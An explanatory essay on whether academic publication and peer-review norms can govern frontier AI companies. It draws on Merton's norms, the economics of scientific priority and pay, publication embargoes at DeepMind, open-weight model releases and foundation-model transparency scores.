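# Whether academic publication and peer-review norms can govern frontier AI research in companies

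## What are academic norms, and what would it mean for them to govern a company?

Academic norms are the mostly unwritten expectations that scientists share about publishing, sharing results, criticising one another's work and giving credit for it. No central authority runs university science. Two physicists on different continents answer to different employers, funders and governments, yet both will try to publish a good result quickly, cite the work they used and expect strangers to check their paper for mistakes. Journals, conferences and grant panels make these expectations routine, chiefly through peer review, in which outside experts assess a paper for a journal or conference.

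Much of the most advanced work in artificial intelligence (AI) now happens in companies. Frontier AI companies are the few firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They hire researchers from universities and submit papers to the same conferences as university groups, but they also sell products and compete with rivals. Whether academic norms can govern these companies depends on what the norms require, why scientists follow them, and how far those reasons still apply inside a business.

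### Merton's four norms and their opposites

The standard account of academic norms comes from *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), by the American sociologist Robert Merton. Nazi ideologues were then sorting physics into Aryan and non-Aryan kinds, and Merton wanted to say what they were attacking. Scientists had never written their norms down, so he inferred four from their habits, their writings about science, and their indignation when somebody broke a rule.

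*Universalism* means that scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, regardless of the race, nationality, class or character of the person making it. Merton wrote that "the Haber process cannot be invalidated by a Nuremberg decree". *Communalism* (Merton called it "communism", which later writers softened) means that findings belong to the scientific community and the discoverer keeps only recognition. Secrecy breaks this norm even when the motive is innocent. Henry Cavendish, for example, kept important discoveries to himself, and to later observers he seemed selfish as well as brilliant.

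Merton attributed scientists' *disinterestedness* to unusually effective policing by their peers. He saw no good evidence that scientists were more honest or generous than other people. Because other experts can test a result, cheating seldom benefits the cheater, and scientists conform "on pain of sanctions" as well as from conscience. *Organised scepticism*, the last of the four norms, means that every claim stays open to expert criticism and that scientists withhold judgement until they have the evidence.

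Merton himself saw that these norms could conflict with commerce. He called communalism incompatible with treating technology as private property, and cited an 1897 American court ruling that an inventor may keep an invention from the public. He also noticed that the policing works because scientists answer to other scientists. The incentive to evade the norms grows when the audience is mostly laypeople, who cannot tell a sound claim from a spurious one. An AI company fits both descriptions, since it owns what its staff discover and sells the results to the general public.

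Merton later gave up the idea of a single consistent code and came to think that a social role carries conflicting expectations. A scientist, for example, ought to publish quickly but also ought not to rush into print. Ian Mitroff developed this idea in *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974), for which he followed 42 prominent scientists who worked on the lunar rocks for three and a half years. PSU Psychology's course notes, *Scientific norms and counter-norms*, reproduce his table pairing each norm with its opposite. Universalism is paired with particularism, which means judging work partly by who did it. Communalism is paired with solitariness, under which discoverers control what happens to their findings and secrecy becomes a moral duty. Disinterestedness is paired with interestedness, or service to one's own circle of colleagues. Organised scepticism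 is paired with organised dogmatism, under which scientists believe completely in their own findings and doubt everyone else's.

Surveys suggest that the counter-norms describe some real scientific behaviour. *Normative dissonance in science*, a survey of 3,247 American scientists with federal health funding, found that most subscribed to the ideals but that, on average, they saw other scientists' behaviour as closer to the counter-norms. People tend to judge their colleagues more harshly than themselves, so the second finding probably overstates the problem. In *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, a small majority of researchers backed communalism, universalism and organised scepticism. Disinterestedness had less support, and a small majority thought that researchers should change their research interests to get funding.

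A company that withholds a result breaks one scientific norm but follows another that working scientists also recognise. Appealing to "the norms of science" therefore settles little until we know which of the two is backed by rewards and penalties.

### What scientists get in exchange for disclosure

In universities the rewards mostly favour disclosure. In *The Economic Logic of "Open Science"* (2003), the economist Paul David describes academic pay as a bargain in two parts. A fixed salary, usually tied to teaching, protects researchers against the large risk that a line of enquiry leads nowhere. The second part is a variable reward for results, which is hard to design. An employer can check that researchers turn up at the laboratory, but attendance is a poor measure of discovery. Nor can an employer pay a flat rate per paper, as it could per ton of coal, because a second paper that reports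 the same finding is worth far less than the first.

Science solves the problem by rewarding priority, that is, being first. The reward is citations and esteem, which lead to promotion, research money, positions of influence and prizes. Colleagues have to see a finding before they can credit it, so a scientist who wants the reward must disclose the finding, and self-interest supports the norm of sharing.

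*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures the reward for being first in structural biology, where teams work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Scientists in that field deposit each structure in a shared database, which hides it until about the time of publication, so two teams can finish the same protein without knowing of each other. The study identified 1,611 such races. The losing paper received 21 per cent fewer citations than the winner, which still gave it 44 per cent of the pair's total, far from a winner-takes-all outcome. But the 822 structural biologists surveyed expected a penalty of 59 per cent. Fear of being beaten may therefore push scientists to disclose more strongly than the actual stakes warrant. The study also found some evidence of particularism, since a well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65 per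 cent of the citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46 per cent.

The bargain also affects what scientists work on. David argues that because colleagues decide which findings matter, researchers tend to choose problems whose solutions will help other researchers, even without government direction.

A company can offer its scientists a different bargain by paying them well for results that nobody outside ever sees, and it may profit most when those results stay secret. David treats open science and proprietary research as two separate systems, the first built to increase the stock of public knowledge and the second to earn money from private knowledge, and he thinks a society needs both. On that view, a secretive company is doing what its own system rewards, and academic norms would have to come from outside it or through the scientists it employs.

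### How AI research reaches the public

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences. The three dominant ones in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data, are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. NeurIPS began in 1987 with about 600 scientists and 90 papers. *NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026) puts the conference's main track for 2026 at 7,896 papers, compared with 6,352 at ICML and 5,355 at ICLR. Journals review papers all year round but play a smaller part. NeurIPS (2026) included 88 papers from three journals in its programme, partly to bring them more attention.

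Review on this scale takes a great deal of volunteer labour. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track received 21,575 valid submissions that year and accepted 5,290, just under a quarter. The conference's fact sheet, NeurIPS (2025), lists 21,921 technical reviewers, about one per submission. Each paper needs several reviewers, so each reviewer has to read several papers. The same sheet lists 641 ethics reviewers, one for every 34 technical reviewers.

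Most readers do not wait for peer reviewers to decide on a paper. AI researchers commonly post a preprint, a paper made public without peer review, usually on the online archive arXiv. This practice is not universal in science. In a survey by Hill and Stein, 80 per cent of structural biologists said that they rarely or never circulate findings before a journal publishes them. Many AI researchers also release their code so that others can run the method.

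Companies also write and publish their own documents about their models. A technical report or system card typically includes test results and an account of the model's risks. A blog post may announce the same model in a few paragraphs. Both can look like scientific papers, with graphs, citations and a long list of contributors.

| Form | Who decides that it appears | What outsiders check beforehand |
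|---|---|---|
| Conference paper | Programme chairs, on reviewers' advice | Soundness, novelty and clarity; reviewers seldom rerun the experiments |
| Journal article | Editors, on reviewers' advice | Much the same, often over several rounds |
| Preprint | The authors | Subject and basic form, but not correctness |
| Technical report or system card | The company | Nothing, unless the company invites an outside evaluator |
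| Company blog post | The company | Nothing |

Whichever form company researchers choose, their employer also decides whether and when they may publish. This internal clearance can be strict, but it is not peer review, because the reviewers work for the company and may weigh its commercial interests along with the quality of the work.

Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as publication. In a public argument with Elon Musk in 2024, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that research counts as science only if others can reproduce it, and as published only once reviewers have checked it for correctness. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, reads this view as a restatement of Merton. By LeCun's standard, neither a system card nor a preprint is a publication, though AI researchers read and cite preprints every day.

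### When a norm governs

A useful test of whether a norm governs a company is whether the company follows it even when doing so harms its interests. The company may lose its lead over a rival, delay a product or have to issue an embarrassing correction. A company can also follow a norm without being governed by it. For example, a firm that publishes a paper on a method it no longer uses is following the norm of communalism, but it gives up nothing and may gain some goodwill.

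The test is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely see what a company gave up by disclosing something. A company may also make that sacrifice for another reason, such as a legal duty, in which case the law governed it and the norm only happened to require the same thing. We therefore have to identify what pressure led the company to act. Academic norms can exert pressure in four ways.

- **Access to venues.** A conference can turn a paper away. The 2026 handbook of NeurIPS, for example, warns that authors who declare false conflicts of interest to influence the choice of reviewers may have their papers rejected without review. The lever grips only companies that want to be in the room, since a blog is always open to them.
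- **Reputation.** Scientists can withhold belief and esteem. David observes that they find results less dependable when the method behind them stays secret.
- **Recruitment.** Researchers who care about publishing can refuse to join a secretive company, or leave it.
- **Funding.** A university scientist who ignores the norms risks losing grants. A company that lives on sales and investment has much less to fear here.

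Academic norms could also govern three different things in a company, and success with one is little evidence of success with the others. The first is disclosure, meaning what the company makes public, which communalism addresses directly. The second is the truth of the company's claims, which organised scepticism and peer review are meant to check. The third is the choice and release of research, meaning which projects the company takes on and which models it releases.

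Merton's norms give the least guidance on this last object. David reads them as requiring that disinterested people keep control of research agendas as well as findings, a condition that a profit-seeking firm can hardly meet. But none of the four norms requires a scientist to forgo a dangerous experiment. Merton came closest in a footnote added after the war, remarking that Hiroshima had made many more scientists aware of the social consequences of their work. Communalism may even discourage such restraint, since it condemns suppressing discoveries and makes no exception for harmful ones.

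Suppose a company finds a way to train AI models at half the usual cost. Its managers want to keep the method secret because rivals could copy it within weeks, but its best researchers threaten to leave unless they can publish, and the company gives in. Communalism has then governed what the company discloses, because the company gave up a real advantage over its rivals to keep its researchers. The conference reviewers then ask for a test on larger models, which shows a saving of only a third. Organised scepticism governs the company's claim when it publishes this smaller figure, even though its sales staff had been quoting the larger one.

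The company uses the money it saves to train a much bigger model, which it releases after a week of safety tests. Reviewers had no say in that decision, and the company broke no academic norm. Its rivals, who have read the paper, can now do the same.

If the managers had won the argument, the company might have kept the method secret and let an outside evaluator audit its training bills. The public would then have had a reliable figure for how much the company saved without knowing how it did so.

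## Why do AI companies publish research at all?

Companies published research long before AI became a business. Sauermann and Stephan (2010), in *Twins or Strangers?*, compared life and physical scientists in universities with those in private firms, using a survey of more than 5,000 people with doctorates. About 60 per cent of the scientists in firms had published within a five-year span. But every paper can help a company's rivals, who can copy the method and learn which problems the company is working on and which of its staff they might hire away. Managers who allow publication therefore usually expect something in return.

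### What a company gets for its papers

The most obvious reason AI companies publish research is to recruit researchers. For about a decade, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, big technology companies drew academics out of universities with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. Publishing let these researchers join a company without giving up academic recognition.

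Papers also help a company look credible. Customers and investors can rarely judge an AI method for themselves, but they can see that a conference accepted the paper and that other researchers cite it. Sauermann and Stephan suggest that start-ups may benefit more than other firms from such signals, presumably because a new company has no sales record.

Companies do science partly because having active researchers makes them more likely to recognise a useful university result and know what to do with it. Publication can also help managers assess their own researchers. A former employee of Google Brain, an AI laboratory inside Google, claimed that the company for some time tied researchers' promotions to outside recognition of their work, because promotion committees had trouble judging the work's scientific quality.

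Outsiders may also improve on a company's work without charging for it. *Bread Upon the Waters* (Shvadron, 2025) examines papers that publicly traded American companies published between 1990 and 2012. The companies' own patents cited only 7 per cent of these papers directly. Outside scientists built on a further 33 per cent in work that the companies' patents then cited. In an extreme example, two IBM researchers discovered the first high-temperature superconductor in 1986. Sixteen IBM patents cited their paper, and Shvadron associates these with $146 million in value for the company. Another 563 IBM patents cited the follow-on research, and those account for $1.9 billion.

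A promising discovery tends to attract both outside interest and company money, so these figures alone don't prove that the outside interest benefited the company. To test this, Shvadron used the fact that print journals group papers into issues more or less at random. A paper that happened to share an issue with prominent authors drew more attention. When this extra attention led to more follow-on research, the company went on to invest more in science, did better at patenting and kept more of its researchers. The effect on retention is surprising because managers often fear that publishing will draw competitors' attention to their best researchers. The benefits were larger where the company owned intellectual property and had its own research capabilities in the area.

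### What researchers give up in order to publish

How much publishing helps a company recruit depends on how much researchers care about it. The economist Scott Stern tried to measure this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). He compared the job offers that each scientist received, rather than average salaries at open and secretive companies. Comparing averages would be misleading because the best scientists may both earn more and choose employers that let them publish.

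*Scientific workforce* (Williams, 2015), a set of lecture notes for an MIT course, explains the design of Stern's study. Stern surveyed biologists finishing their first postdoctoral fellowship at a leading medical centre or university, and collected 164 job offers from 66 people who had received more than one. He recorded the salary in each offer, whether the employer permitted publication, how strongly it rewarded it, and whether the researcher could continue existing projects. When Stern compared offers to the same person, science-oriented employers paid about 20 per cent less, although they did not appear to pay less across the whole group. The pattern was similar when he left out university jobs.

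Stern's model shows why the result could have gone the other way. Suppose that an open research environment makes a scientist more productive by an amount β, and that the scientist captures a share φ of this gain when negotiating pay. Suppose also that the scientist would give up an amount α to work in such an environment. The difference in pay between an open and a closed employer is then

φβ − α

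An open employer pays less only if the scientist values openness more than their share of the productivity gain. Stern scales both terms by the scientist's ability. In this model the 20 per cent discount is a net figure, so the taste for openness could be stronger than the discount suggests.

Scientists differ widely in how much they value publishing. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) studied more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to enter the job market. Some would not give up publishing at almost any price, but over a third of those most likely to look for research jobs in industry would give it up without extra pay. Candidates put a higher price on publishing if they wanted recognition from their peers or wanted to contribute to society, and a lower one if they cared more about money.

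In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept from firms that differed only in their publishing policy. Candidates from top institutions, and those who thought themselves highly able, asked for more even when they would be free to publish, so a company cannot hire them cheaply by offering openness. Sauermann and Roach concluded that a firm can keep its results secret fairly cheaply by hiring people who care little about publishing, some of whom seemed to regard it as a burden. Such a firm may end up with a less able workforce, though.

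Stern's evidence comes from real job offers but covers only 66 people, while the surveys cover many more people but ask about hypothetical choices. Neither measures how much salary AI researchers today would give up to publish. Still, both suggest that many scientists will accept lower salaries in order to publish, and the surveys suggest that a sizeable minority of those heading for industry will not.

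The reason researchers accept lower pay to publish also matters. Williams points out that Stern's result could reflect ambition as much as devotion to science, since publications help a researcher find the next job. In AI, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, found that one acceptance at a leading conference raised an author's chance of moving to a top firm by 2 to 6 percentage points. A scientist who believes in openness may accept lower pay indefinitely, but *The Price of Silence* notes that one who publishes to build a reputation may later ask for higher pay or leave, which ends the company's saving.

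### When secrecy becomes worth more

A company's decision can be written as an inequality. It publishes when

N × d + B > T × V

where N is the number of researchers, d is the pay that each gives up per year for the right to publish, and B is the yearly value of the other benefits, such as credibility and follow-on research. On the other side, T is the number of months by which a year's papers shorten the company's lead over its rivals, and V is what each month of lead is worth.

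In this invented example, a company has 200 researchers who each accept $50,000 a year less in pay in return for being able to publish. This saves the company $10 million a year. Its papers shorten its lead by three months. B is zero to keep the sum simple.

Suppose publishing shortens a company's lead by three months and brings a benefit worth $10 million. If a month of lead is worth $2 million, publishing costs the company $6 million and leaves it $4 million better off. At $50 million a month, publishing costs $150 million and leaves the company $140 million worse off, even though its researchers care about openness just as much. The company stops publishing once a month of lead is worth more than about $3.3 million, unless other benefits make up the difference.

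If a norm affects a company only through recruitment, the company will therefore do better to pay its researchers to keep quiet whenever secrecy is worth more to it than the extra pay they demand. In the second case, secrecy would become the worse choice only if each of the 200 researchers demanded more than $750,000 a year in extra pay. AI companies can afford large sums for people they want. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* mentions a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to a single researcher, or $62.5 million a year, which is more than six times the whole saving in the example.

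The saving may also be smaller. If a third of the 200 researchers would have given up publishing without extra pay, as Sauermann and Roach's survey suggests some would, the company saves only about $6.7 million. That barely covers the cost of publishing even when a month's lead is worth $2 million.

The amount d also depends on other employers. Researchers can credibly threaten to leave only if they have somewhere to go, and for many kinds of AI research that means another company with enormous computing power. When several such companies encourage publication, each has to match the others. If they all become secretive, a researcher who insists on publishing may have to return to a university and do smaller experiments. So the norm could hold for years while companies compete to look open, then weaken quickly once a few of them stop. Semafor dates the change in companies' calculations to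 OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022, which sped up the race to turn AI research into products.

Managers can decide paper by paper whether to publish. MIT researcher Nur Ahmed studied how they choose in *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*, linking 200 million job advertisements to 1.1 million publications from the American AI industry. Firms trying to recruit AI specialists published more AI papers, mainly in the fields where they were hiring. To test whether recruitment was the cause, Ahmed used differences in how exposed firms were to AI, which affect their demand for AI staff but should not directly affect how much they publish.

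The papers that firms released to attract staff tended to be the less commercially valuable ones. A company that selects papers this way can keep most of the savings on researchers' pay while giving away very little of its lead. A long list of conference papers is therefore weak evidence that communalism governs what a company discloses, since the company may have withheld every result whose publication would have hurt its business.

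Secrecy may also be less useful than managers assume. In three of the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers doubted that a laboratory could keep its advantage by withholding results. Staff change jobs, spies steal information, and rivals often discover the same thing independently. If a competitor would have found the method next month anyway, publishing it today gives up at most a month's lead. But a paper reaches all competitors at once, when a leak might have reached only one or two.

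### Why a patent protects a drug better than an AI method

Drug companies face the same inequality, but patents make it much easier for them to publish. A drug patent usually covers a particular molecule. A rival copying the drug has to sell that molecule, so anyone can detect the copy by buying and testing it. The company can therefore file for a patent and then publish the science. Competitors learn how the drug works but cannot legally sell it until the patent expires, so the company loses relatively little of its lead by publishing. Many of the firms that hire biologists like those in Stern's sample have this protection. AI researchers may care about publishing just as much as biologists do, but their employers risk more by allowing it.

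A method for training an AI model is hard to protect with a patent. It consists largely of mathematical steps, which patent offices and courts are reluctant to protect, and a competitor can often change a few steps to avoid infringing. Competitors also use the method inside their own data centres, where the patent holder can't see it. Even a strong patent may be granted only after the field has moved on. Companies can instead keep the method as a trade secret, which costs little and has no fixed expiry date, but they lose that protection as soon as they publish it.

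Ahmed's argument about AI begins from this difference. A paper gives the firm that publishes it no property rights and makes the idea easier for others to take. An earlier version of the study, *The Big Reveal* (2022), found that the shortage of AI scientists led firms to publish more, especially when they wanted people with doctorates, but did not increase the number of projects they disclosed in both a patent and a paper, so the extra openness came without extra legal protection.

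The best-known example is *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by eight researchers, most of them at Google. It introduced the Transformer, a design for neural networks, the layered mathematical systems behind modern AI. Earlier language models mostly processed a sentence one word at a time. A Transformer calculates how strongly each word bears on the others, and during training it can do this for all the words at once. Researchers could therefore spread the work over many chips and train much larger models. The paper described the design in enough detail for others to build it, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT, where the "T" stands for Transformer.

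Google also obtained an American patent on the design, but competitors built their products on Transformers anyway. When Google published the design in 2017, nobody was selling a chatbot like ChatGPT, and its managers had little reason to think that a month's lead in language models was worth much. Google also used the Transformer in its own products and benefited from the improvements that thousands of outsiders made to it. We cannot know whether Google lost more than it gained by publishing. A company has to guess the value of its lead when it publishes, and managers who remember the Transformer will probably guess higher next time.

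### Companies that gain by giving their models away

Some companies gain more from openness than they lose, even without patents. The main examples in 2026 are Chinese developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) anyone can download. Since DeepSeek released a capable open-weight model in January 2025, observers have speculated that the Chinese government would force its companies to become more closed. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, finds that the releases have continued. OpenAI and Anthropic now compete with cheaper models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, which customers can adapt and run on their own machines.

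A company can give a model away and still charge for it, as Alibaba does. On 3 August 2026 it released Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model, and said it would publish the parameters the following week. According to *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the two companies aim to reduce costs and remove barriers for developers and users. But Alibaba also sells access to the model on its own servers. Overseas customers pay $2 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) they send to the model and $6 per million it produces. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so plenty of people who like the free version will find it easier to pay Alibaba to run it.

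Three days after Moonshot unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because it lacked the computing power to meet demand. It still planned to release the model's parameters later that month. Krywko (2026) argues in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that this makes commercial sense, since other organisations can then run K3 on their own hardware and spread it further than Moonshot could. This is a journalist's explanation, and Moonshot has not confirmed it. In October 2026, an AI investor told Yicai Global, in *Chinese AI Models Gain Ground Overseas as Open Source Challenges US Rivals*, that Chinese models were gaining ground abroad as more companies turned to open alternatives. If so, openness is bringing these developers customers they might not otherwise have reached.

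Developers also get help from the people who use their models. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) drew on interviews with 17 people from 14 open language-model projects. Outsiders tested the projects' software, suggested improvements and adapted models to languages the original developers had covered poorly. Academic research on the models also gave the developers useful feedback, much as outside physicists had for IBM.

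The same interviews show that some open-weight projects treated their training process as a corporate secret, and that developers were often reluctant to release datasets that were expensive to assemble. Someone who downloads a model can use and modify it without learning how to make another one. Merton's communalism concerns findings, and a company can release a model's parameters while withholding the most valuable findings behind it.

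B is large for these companies because free models win users and attract improvements. Many of them are also trying to catch up with American rivals, so they have less of a lead to give away. A Chinese developer that moved clearly ahead might decide its next model was too valuable to release.

The Chinese government could also decide whether a company keeps releasing its models openly. In July 2026 the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging open source, which some observers took as a promise that open releases would continue. In the same speech he asked for AI to remain secure and controllable. Anyone with enough computing power can use an open-weight model for cyberattacks, and its developer has no practical way to recall the copies. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two aims, so a company could lose permission to release models openly while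 it would still benefit from doing so.

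## What do frontier AI companies publish and withhold today?

Frontier AI companies still publish a lot of research, but they now disclose less about how they build their models. Outsiders can't count what a company withholds, so the best evidence comes from counts of published papers, employees' accounts of how their companies clear research for publication, and researchers' checks of what developers disclose about their models.

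### Papers from AI start-ups

In July 2026 John Ioannidis, who studies research practices at Stanford University, and his colleagues posted a preprint on bioRxiv about 317 AI start-ups worth more than $1 billion each. They counted a paper only if its first or last author was from the company. By convention in many sciences, the first author did most of the work and the last author led the group, so their count includes research that a company led and excludes papers to which its staff only contributed.

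By this count, the start-ups had produced 1,389 peer-reviewed papers and 688 preprints. NeurIPS alone accepted almost four times as many peer-reviewed papers in 2025. More than half of the start-ups had no papers, and citations were concentrated in a few companies. OpenAI had the most citations, followed by Megvii, a Chinese image-recognition company, and Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models. Anthropic came seventh. Even at OpenAI, only eight people had five or more qualifying papers.

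A company can have a low count without hiding anything. Many start-ups build products on other companies' models and may have no findings to publish, and a young firm looking for customers may not have time to write papers. The count also misses the blog posts and technical reports that OpenAI and Anthropic use to announce many of their results, and it excludes Google because Google is not a start-up. The study is better evidence about peer review, since it shows that no journal or conference has reviewed research led by the companies without papers, whatever they say about their technology.

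### Internal clearance at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, built its reputation on publishing important papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind research scientists, reported that the laboratory had made publishing harder. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers about generative AI were now held for six months, and researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said they could not imagine the laboratory releasing the Transformer paper today. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind delayed some papers and stopped others.

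According to a summary on the personal blog joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind replied that the rules save researchers wasted effort by telling them early which work they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. Both statements are compatible with what the scientists said, because a laboratory could publish 300 papers a year and hold back only the five that its competitors would most like to read.

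An embargo makes commercial sense. Suppose rivals would need eight months to discover a new training method themselves. If DeepMind publishes at once, it gives away eight months of its lead. If it waits six months, it gives away only two, and it keeps most of the recruiting benefit of openness because its researchers still get their paper.

Waiting to publish can hurt the researchers, because another team may publish the same idea first and, as Hill and Stein found in structural biology, take the larger share of the citations. People outside the company lose as well. The head of a European start-up argued in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) that the rules would slow progress in AI.

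Three former researchers made a more serious complaint, that DeepMind was most reluctant to share papers that competitors could exploit and papers that made Gemini, Google's own family of models, look bad compared with other models. Withholding either kind limits what the public learns, but withholding unfavorable comparisons can also mislead readers, even if every published paper is correct. For example, if DeepMind compared Gemini with a rival on ten tasks and published its six wins but only one of its four losses, readers would think that Gemini nearly always wins. Peer reviewers would be unlikely to notice, because they see only the papers submitted to them.

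These accounts deserve some caution. Seven people are a small part of a large laboratory, and some had left it. Many news outlets repeated the story, but they were all relying on the same article in the Financial Times. The rules may also have changed since then. Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind when it introduced them, stopped running it day to day in August 2026 and became its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体's *谷歌AI大换血，背后究竟发生了什么？*

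### What developers reveal about their models

Besides reading a company's research papers, outsiders may want to know a model's size, its training data and how its developer tested it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, tracks some of these facts using a hand-picked list of notable models from the research group Epoch AI. Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 and released it as open source for four. In 2020, they withheld the code about as often as they released it as open source. Without the code, other researchers will struggle to reproduce a model or check how its developer made it.

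OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the parameter count, amount of training data and length of training for several of their largest models. The largest reported models have stayed near one trillion parameters for three years, probably because the companies with the biggest models no longer report their size. Computing power is harder to keep secret because Epoch can estimate it from the hardware a company used, the number of calculations a model's design requires, or the model's performance on tests.

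*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed measure of what companies disclose about their foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. It scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, giving a point for each fact that a developer had disclosed in enough detail. Of the indicators, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power and labour; 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks and release; and 36 cover what happens once people use it. Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed 89 per cent of the time.

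The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM came first with 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney shared last place with 14. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26.

The totals don't show the large differences between topics. This table gives the percentage of indicators that each of four developers satisfied, and the average for all 13 developers.

| Topic | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Average |
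|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data: size, languages, subjects, access | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 15 |
| Computing power, energy and hardware | 0 | 11 | 0 | 44 | 26 |
| Model's size, design and origins | 25 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 38 |
| Risks and how the developer tested for them | 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 32 |
| Safety measures in the model | 80 | 40 | 80 | 20 | 37 |
| Release and later changes | 75 | 88 | 63 | 63 | 69 |
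| Rules for users | 100 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 69 |

Each topic has between four and nine indicators, so one extra disclosure can move a score by 20 points or more. Even so, the scores clearly show that Anthropic and OpenAI reveal a fair amount about safety and almost nothing about how they made their models, while DeepSeek does the reverse. This is partly because DeepSeek releases its models' parameters. Anyone who downloads a model can see its size and much of its design, so there would be no point in keeping those facts secret.

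Companies have reason to hide their training data both from rivals, who could copy a good selection of data, and from copyright holders, who could use the details in court. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. A company might therefore withhold these details even if it had no competitors, and a stronger norm of sharing among scientists would not remove the legal risk. European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

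### Have companies become more secretive?

The average score on the Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Much of that drop comes from changes in the index. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025, while 55 were new. The researchers also made several of the old ones stricter. In 2024, for example, a company could earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained into the model.

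DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney entered the index for the first time in 2025, and all four scored below average. Without them the average would have been about 49, so their arrival accounts for nearly half of the fall in the average score.

Some companies disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, revealed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its model in 2024, but not in 2025. Fewer companies now describe the stages of training and the purpose of each. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that 30 per cent of the companies it contacted agreed to prepare a report about themselves, down from 74 per cent a year earlier. Meta's score fell by 29 points, or about half. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

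The drop in participation matters because a company's score partly depends on how much effort it puts into responding. After the researchers sent their first assessments, companies replied with corrections and new disclosures that raised their scores by almost ten points on average. A company that doesn't take part may therefore look more secretive than it is. Anthropic filed no report in 2025 but still outscored OpenAI, which filed one.

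Stanford HAI also reports the fall in the average score, but this isn't separate confirmation because its figures come from the Transparency Index. Its data on training code are better evidence, because they come from Epoch's list and cover more than a decade. Together, the two sources are good evidence that the companies with the most capable models now say less about how they make them, but they don't support a precise figure for the decline.

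### Why IBM can afford to be open

Wan and colleagues argue that companies largely choose how open to be. The 13 developers face similar market pressures, yet IBM satisfied all 34 indicators about what went into its model, while Midjourney and Mistral satisfied none. If the market forced companies to be secretive, IBM could not have been so open.

But IBM has less to lose from openness. It put the total cost of its Granite model at $10 million: $4 million on processing data, $2 million on finding good training settings, $2 million on the main training run and $2 million on later training and experiments. Knowing how to make a small, cheap model is worth little to OpenAI or Google. Openness also helps IBM sell to its customers, which are businesses that build the model into their own products. They take on some of the risk if the model misbehaves or was trained on pirated books, so unlike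 most chatbot users, they have a reason to ask about its training data.

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Amazon does too but scored only 39, so having business customers does not guarantee openness. Still, IBM's score is more likely due to its customers than to scientific norms. Its 95 points are not strong evidence that communalism governs it, because the test is whether a company discloses things against its own interests.

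Five large American developers, by contrast, all finished in the middle of the index: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same mark on 85 of the 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, public criticism can bring a company up to roughly the level of its peers but has little effect beyond that.

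### What companies still share

Companies are more willing to publish discoveries made with AI than to explain how they built the AI. A discovery in biology brings a company prestige without helping its rivals build better chatbots. DeepMind's AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, helped win Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper a Nobel Prize. More than two million researchers in 190 countries have used it, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

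On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four mathematics papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. An unreleased version of its model Claude had found the results, so outsiders could read the papers but could not use the model.

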